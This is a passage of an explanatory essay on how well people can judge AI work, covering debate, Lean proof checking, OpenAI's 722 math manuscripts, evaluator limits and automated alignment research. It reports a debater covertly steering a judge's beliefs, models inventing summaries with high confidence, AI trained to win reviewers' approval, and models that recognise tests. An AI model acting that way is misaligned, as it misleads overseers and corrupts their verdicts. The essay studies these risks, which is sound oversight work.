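A debate can lead a judge to the right verdict and still leave her with a slanted picture. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that it is using only true evidence, but choose evidence that points to neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge would be right that the bridge is unsafe, but she might also blame the maintenance crew, although nobody had debated who was at fault.

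In debates about probabilities, a debater can provably convey information about a second question without much affecting its chance of winning. It has some freedom in what it reports because the judge allows for small inaccuracies, and the information it conveys this way builds up over many rounds.

A partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge a consistent lean in the reports over several rounds, even if no single report is far enough off to challenge. Averaging over 100 rounds reveals leans about a tenth the size of the smallest that a single round would reveal. The judge has to do more work, though, and the check catches only the kind of steering that the paper models.

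Holland and colleagues didn't test any human judges. They measure how much the judge could learn about the second question, not whether she ends up believing something false. What she learns may be true, since poor maintenance may have damaged the bridge. Their result matters most when people use a debate for more than its verdict, for example when an inspector reads the transcript to decide whom to prosecute.

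### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, a computer can take over much of the judging. An author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Fatigue and fluent style don't affect the result.

But people still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might carelessly write that for every even number n above 2 there are numbers p and q such that, *if* p and q are prime, then p + q = n. This is trivial to prove, because choosing p = 4, which isn't prime, makes the "if" part false and so the whole statement true for every n. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but it wouldn't be a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

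Reading one formal statement is usually much easier than checking a long proof. It can still be hard if the statement depends on many definitions, since a mistake in any of them can change its meaning.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results (Business Standard, *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). About 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*).

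The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs in some and correcting claims in others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Townsend, who thought OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first. OpenAI had done something like that in August, when, Quartz (2026) reports, it released solutions to ten old problems, all with complete Lean proofs. None of those proofs contained "sorry", which an author can write in Lean in place of a missing step.

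Three withdrawals out of 722 don't give an error rate, because readers had only had a day to look for errors. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

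A Lean proof doesn't show whether a result is new or worth having. Infobae reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof. Some manuscripts were also hard to follow. Melissa Lee, another mathematician, wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A proof that a computer accepts and nobody understands can establish a theorem, but mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere.

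Formal proofs about AI itself leave even more for people to judge. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) checked some of their theorems by computer, but they point out that this doesn't show whether their definitions describe real systems. Someone could similarly prove that a system is "safe" under a definition that overlooks most of the ways it could do harm.

### Judges who see only other verdicts

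When one judge isn't good enough, a second judge can check the first, and a third can check the second. Mason and Anand prove that this adds no information if each judge sees only what the one before passes on.

In one example, someone asks a language model what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The model may summarise the study correctly if it exists, or invent an equally plausible summary if it doesn't. A judge who has no time to look for the study will give both summaries the same verdict. A second judge who sees only that verdict can't tell the two cases apart, and neither can any judge after her. Training the model on these verdicts would reward true and invented summaries equally.

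The result depends on the later judges having no other source of information. If the second judge reads the summary herself and then looks for the study, she may well find the problem. Mason and Anand state this exception, and it covers much ordinary checking. For example, an appeal court may read the evidence as well as the lower court's decision.

A later judge can also make better use of the same information. Mason and Anand asked four small language models how confident they were in their answers and found that confidence tended to be higher when the models were making things up. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separating good answers from bad ones and 0.5 is chance, the models' confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36. Anyone who knew this could reverse the confidence ratings and score between 0.64 and 0.72. A second judge who knows the first judge's record can correct the first judge's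 verdicts in the same way, even without seeing the original answers. But, as Agolli's example showed, the second judge would need to know how often the first is right when they disagree.

### Distinctions that the evaluator cannot draw

A test can't reveal a difference that the person marking it doesn't notice. Mahran's preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) builds a mathematical theory on this idea. The theory describes each judge, human or artificial, by the cases that judge can and can't tell apart.

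In one worked example, a solution to a problem has reasoning that is either valid or flawed and a final answer from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible solutions. One grader reads only the final answer, so she sorts the solutions into ten groups, each containing one solution with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning. If a system mistakes 8s for 3s, she can discover this by testing it on both. But however many solutions she tests it on, she can't find out whether the system reads the reasoning, because she doesn't read it herself.

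Mahran proves a general version with what he calls the *echo test*. The evaluator sends the system an input, and the system passes if it returns something she can't tell apart from what she sent. A system that passes on every possible input must be able to draw every distinction that she can, but it might also draw many more that the test wouldn't show. To conclude from a failure that the system can't draw some distinction, the evaluator must assume that it would have passed if it could.

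The proof assumes that an evaluator can tell two given cases apart either every time or never, that the system always gives the same reply to the same input, and that the evaluator tests every case. Real judges notice a subtle error on some days and miss it on others, and nobody can test every case. Telling cases apart also does not require understanding them, since a program that copies its input passes the echo test without being able to solve anything.

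A second evaluator helps if she notices something the first one misses. With help from someone who reads only the reasoning, the grader who reads only the final answers could tell all 20 solutions apart, but another grader who reads only final answers would add nothing.

This seems to conflict with Condorcet's result, in which five similar judges do better than one, but Condorcet's judges make random slips, which Mahran's theory leaves out. When a grader misreads an 8, a second grader of the same kind will often catch the mistake, but no number of graders who never read the reasoning will find a flaw in it.

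Mahran also describes a regress. Showing exactly what an evaluator can and can't tell apart requires a sharper evaluator, who has limits of her own, and so on. He concludes that the series has no privileged end point. This resembles the circularity of using human judgement to check itself, except that each new evaluator may be able to tell more apart than the one before.

The regress prevents a complete account of an evaluator's limits, but people rarely need one. To find out whether a grader can spot a certain kind of flaw, a colleague can put that flaw into some sound solutions and see whether the grader marks them differently. The colleague knows which solutions are flawed because she changed them, so she doesn't have to be better than the grader at finding flaws. The test covers only flaws that somebody has thought of, and the original solutions have to be sound.

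### AI-written alignment research

AI developers hope to use AI for *alignment research*, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. If AI systems could do this work well, they might help make their more capable successors safe. But somebody has to judge the work, and an undetected mistake could carry over into the next system.

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, argued in 2022 that people could manage this because evaluation is generally easier than generation. It is easier to choose a good phone than to design one, and to review a scientific paper than to write it. On this view, people don't have to be as good at research as the AI system, as long as they can recognise good research.

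John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied in the same year that evaluation isn't generally easier than production, because a producer can choose an easy case while an evaluator has to deal with whatever she is given. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

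An evaluator can avoid some of this difficulty by accepting only work she can check. If she can reject any program that comes without a proof that it stops, she doesn't have to work out for every possible program whether it stops. This works well as long as enough good work comes in a form she can check.

Wentworth also gave the example of single-hose portable air conditioners, which blow some of the room's air outside, so warm air leaks in to replace it. Buyers feel cold air from the machine and may never notice that it cools the room less well than it could. Leike's example of choosing a phone doesn't account for this failure of evaluation. But a buyer with a thermometer could run two models in the same room and compare them. Buyers who miss the problem lack a good test, and so do many of the graders in studies of AI's work.

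In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks the question down by type of research. *Empirical* alignment research uses experiments, such as testing whether a training method makes models more honest. Other people can repeat an experiment, and an idea that doesn't work will often fail visibly. *Conceptual* alignment research consists mostly of arguments, for example about what goals a system far more capable than today's would have. Experiments and proofs can't settle these arguments, and experts often disagree about them.

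Carlsmith thinks automating empirical research first would help. AI systems could then run experiments that improve people's methods of evaluation, and people could use those methods later to evaluate conceptual work. He also distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. If people had good evidence that a system reasons carefully and isn't trying to mislead them, they could give some weight to its arguments even when they couldn't fully check them, much as they do with a trusted colleague's.

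This is a sensible order of work, but people still need conceptual judgement to interpret experiments. Even if a training method makes today's models more honest on every test, someone must judge whether it will do the same for a model that is much better at recognising tests.

### Whether people can judge their own research

A critic might object that people have always had to judge alignment research themselves. If they can't tell whether an AI system's argument is sound, why should they trust their verdicts on human arguments, including their own? This *parity objection* has some force. Anyone who rejects AI-written conceptual research because nobody can evaluate it, but relies on similar research by humans, needs to explain the difference.

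Part of the explanation is that the reliability of accepted work depends on its authors as well as its reviewers. The table shows one reviewer with three kinds of author. The numbers are made up, except for the last column, which is calculated from the others.

| Author | Papers that are sound | Sound papers accepted | Unsound papers accepted | Accepted papers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
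| Human researchers | 50% | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| AI trained to win approval | 50% | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| AI that is also more often right | 80% | 80% | 60% | 84% |

The second row reflects what Wen and colleagues found when they trained a model to win approval. There, people are right to trust the reviewer's verdicts on human work more than her verdicts on AI work. In the third row, the AI system is right often enough that the papers she accepts from it are more reliable than those she accepts from people, even though she is worse at spotting its mistakes than theirs. So a reviewer's weakness at judging AI work doesn't by itself show that people should prefer human work.

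People who write an argument know things that a reader doesn't, such as which steps they guessed and which they checked twice. This helps them judge their own work, although they also want it to be right. Human researchers tend to make different mistakes, while copies of one AI model may all make the same one. A system that writes hundreds of papers a month also leaves reviewers less time for each.

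The second half of the objection is about how people could judge the claim that they can't evaluate conceptual alignment research. The arguments for that claim, including Wentworth's and many of Carlsmith's, are themselves conceptual alignment research. So if the claim is that people can't evaluate such work at all, it undermines itself, like a philosophical argument that no philosophical belief is justified.

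Counting disagreements can support the more moderate claim that people often evaluate such work badly. Christensen's case for doubting philosophers also relied on counting disagreements. If ten experts split evenly over whether a paper's main argument is sound, five of them are wrong, whichever answer is right.

Researchers could also plant mistakes in sound arguments and count how many the reviewers find. If reviewers missed most of them, that would be good evidence that they often accept unsound work, and that evidence wouldn't depend on the reviewers' own opinions. If they found most of them, that would be weaker evidence that they are reliable, since an AI system may make mistakes that nobody thought to plant.
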